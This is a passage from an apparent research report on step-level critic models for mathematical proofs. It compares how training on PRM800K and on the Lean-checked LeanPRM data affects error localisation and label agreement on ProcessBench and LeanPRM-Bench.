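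Hiding the later steps had the opposite effect, and localisation fell to 0.196 when the critics saw a solution one step at a time. This doesn't contradict the Hard2Verify result, because those critics labelled every step after reading the whole solution. The physics critics had to judge each step before they saw what followed, and every extra step gave them another chance to raise a false alarm.

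Counting a flag on a neighbouring step as a match did not improve the critics' scores after correction for chance, because their misplaced flags were seldom next to the labelled step. The critics misplaced the flag in about 36% of all cases, and the looser rule turned 11 percentage points of these into matches. That is roughly 31% of the misplaced flags, compared with about 25% of misplaced flags when placement is random.

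As with the pilot's annotators, step boundaries were therefore not the main problem, but this doesn't rule out disputes between distant steps. In the falling-body example, the mistake that determines the answer occurs at step 7, and a critic that names that step is five steps away from the label.

### The effect of the labelling convention

A critic can also lose points because it learned a different rule from the one used to label the benchmark. In the experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the small model trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on LeanPRM by 8.1 points on ProcessBench but trailed it on the other four benchmarks. Training on LeanPRM barely changed the original model's ProcessBench score, although it improved every other score in the table.

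Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the 8.1-point difference comes from the labelling convention, because a critic trained on LeanPRM may flag gaps that the ProcessBench annotators excused. They didn't test this directly.

The PRM800K model's training data was also more varied and closer to the ProcessBench problems. PRM800K consists of short solutions to problems from MATH, one of the four sources of ProcessBench problems, whereas LeanPRM consists of proofs. Both models trained on 32,000 examples, but the LeanPRM model went through about 10,000 proofs three times, while the PRM800K model used less than half of its 70,502 solutions, each only once.

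Gan and colleagues found that step labels matter much more for ProcessBench than for choosing between finished solutions. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's step labels together with labels for whether final answers were correct. Without the step labels, its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 56.2, but its accuracy at picking the best of several solutions fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether the step labels taught the PRM to locate errors or to locate them where human annotators would.

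The most direct evidence for the convention explanation comes from a separate, longer run on LeanPRM data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted how often the model flagged a step earlier than the labelled one in ProcessBench. The count rose from 158 after 532 updates to 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. If the model checked each of the 2,221 solutions with an error label once, the share with early flags rose from 7% to 17%. At the end of the run, the model's F1 was 72.6, slightly below the untrained model's.

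The convention explanation predicts more early flags, but a model that had become quicker to flag anything would also produce them. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out, the first checkpoint also had different training data. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms on error-free solutions or the number of early flags from the model trained on PRM800K, both of which would help.

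Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest an audit of the early flags. Experts could judge each flagged step without knowing that a critic had flagged it, with some unflagged steps mixed in. Each possible verdict would have a different implication:

- If the step is false, the annotators missed an error and the label is wrong.
- If it is true but has a gap that affects the solution's validity, the label is wrong under ProcessBench's own rule, though experts may disagree about the gap.
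- If it is true and has only a minor gap, the critic and the benchmark follow different conventions.
- If it is true and well supported, the critic is wrong.

If most of the 379 flags fell on minor gaps, the convention explanation would be much stronger. Measuring label noise across ProcessBench would still require relabelling a random sample.

An easier test would be to add ProcessBench's definition of an error to the prompt. If the commercial models then made fewer early flags and scored higher, part of their shortfall would have come from the original instructions.

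### Labels from a proof checker

LeanPRM avoids disputes between annotators by not using annotators. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean. For each one, a Claude model wrote the paired prose and code in a single attempt. The researchers gave it no feedback from Lean, because it would have used the feedback to repair the mistakes they wanted to label.

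After Lean checked the code, a second model call sorted mathematical faults from coding faults. It could try once to repair a coding fault, and it could discard a proof whose prose and code didn't match. The filtered dataset contained 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 had an error.

Lean is extremely reliable at checking code, but a line of code can fail even when the matching sentence is correct. For example, the model might have cited a theorem by the wrong name. A language model judges whether the sentence itself is wrong, and its judgement can be as debatable as a human annotator's.

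Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed the label on one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In a further audit, it judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. It found 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound in each of the four classes that concern faults in the code, so the researchers removed those classes from the dataset.

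Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept the six classes of mathematical error and audited the two largest, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities. In each of these two classes, Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps to be true and adequately justified. Across both classes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sound steps is about 32% to 56%. The researchers explain that most of these sound steps had code that failed for formal reasons, and that the second model call misclassified those failures as mathematical errors.

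The auditor could be wrong too. It was told to accept a step that a strong grader would accept, which may be a more lenient standard than the rule used for the labels. But it was also told that a proof checker had flagged the step as incorrect, which might have made it less willing to call the step sound. A panel of mathematicians would be more convincing than a single model, but they would still have to agree on how much justification is enough.

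The audit suggests a rough ceiling for scores on LeanPRM-Bench, which contains 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. If all the proofs labeled correct are correct and 43% of the flagged steps are sound, a critic applying the auditor's standard would score about 78%. The commercial models scored between 71.7 and 80.3, which is consistent with this estimate. However, the estimate assumes that labels are as noisy in the four unaudited classes of mathematical error as in the two audited ones, and the auditor was one of the critics.

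The commercial models' mistakes also overlap. In their original runs, all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their mistakes were independent, their individual error rates of 20% to 28% would produce fewer than one such proof. The labels may be wrong, or may follow conventions that the prompt didn't mention, such as LeanPRM's rule for unfinished proofs. The proofs may also be hard for all four models. Three of the four models are Claude models, and Claude models wrote the proofs, so they may share blind spots.

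The small model from the longer LeanPRM training run labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly as recorded. Over three runs, it matched the recorded labels on 29.5% of the proofs, compared with 11.5% for the model trained on PRM800K and 7.7% for the untrained one. Training on LeanPRM's data therefore helps a model predict these labels. This could be because the model learns to spot gaps in proofs or because it learns how the pipeline labels them.

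In another 12 proofs, the four commercial models matched the recorded labels but the small model didn't. In one of these, step 8 states a false algebraic identity, which a reader can check by expanding both sides. All four commercial models flagged it, as did the model trained on PRM800K, but the model from the longer LeanPRM run accepted the whole proof. That model still scored 78.7 on the benchmark, higher than three of the four commercial models.
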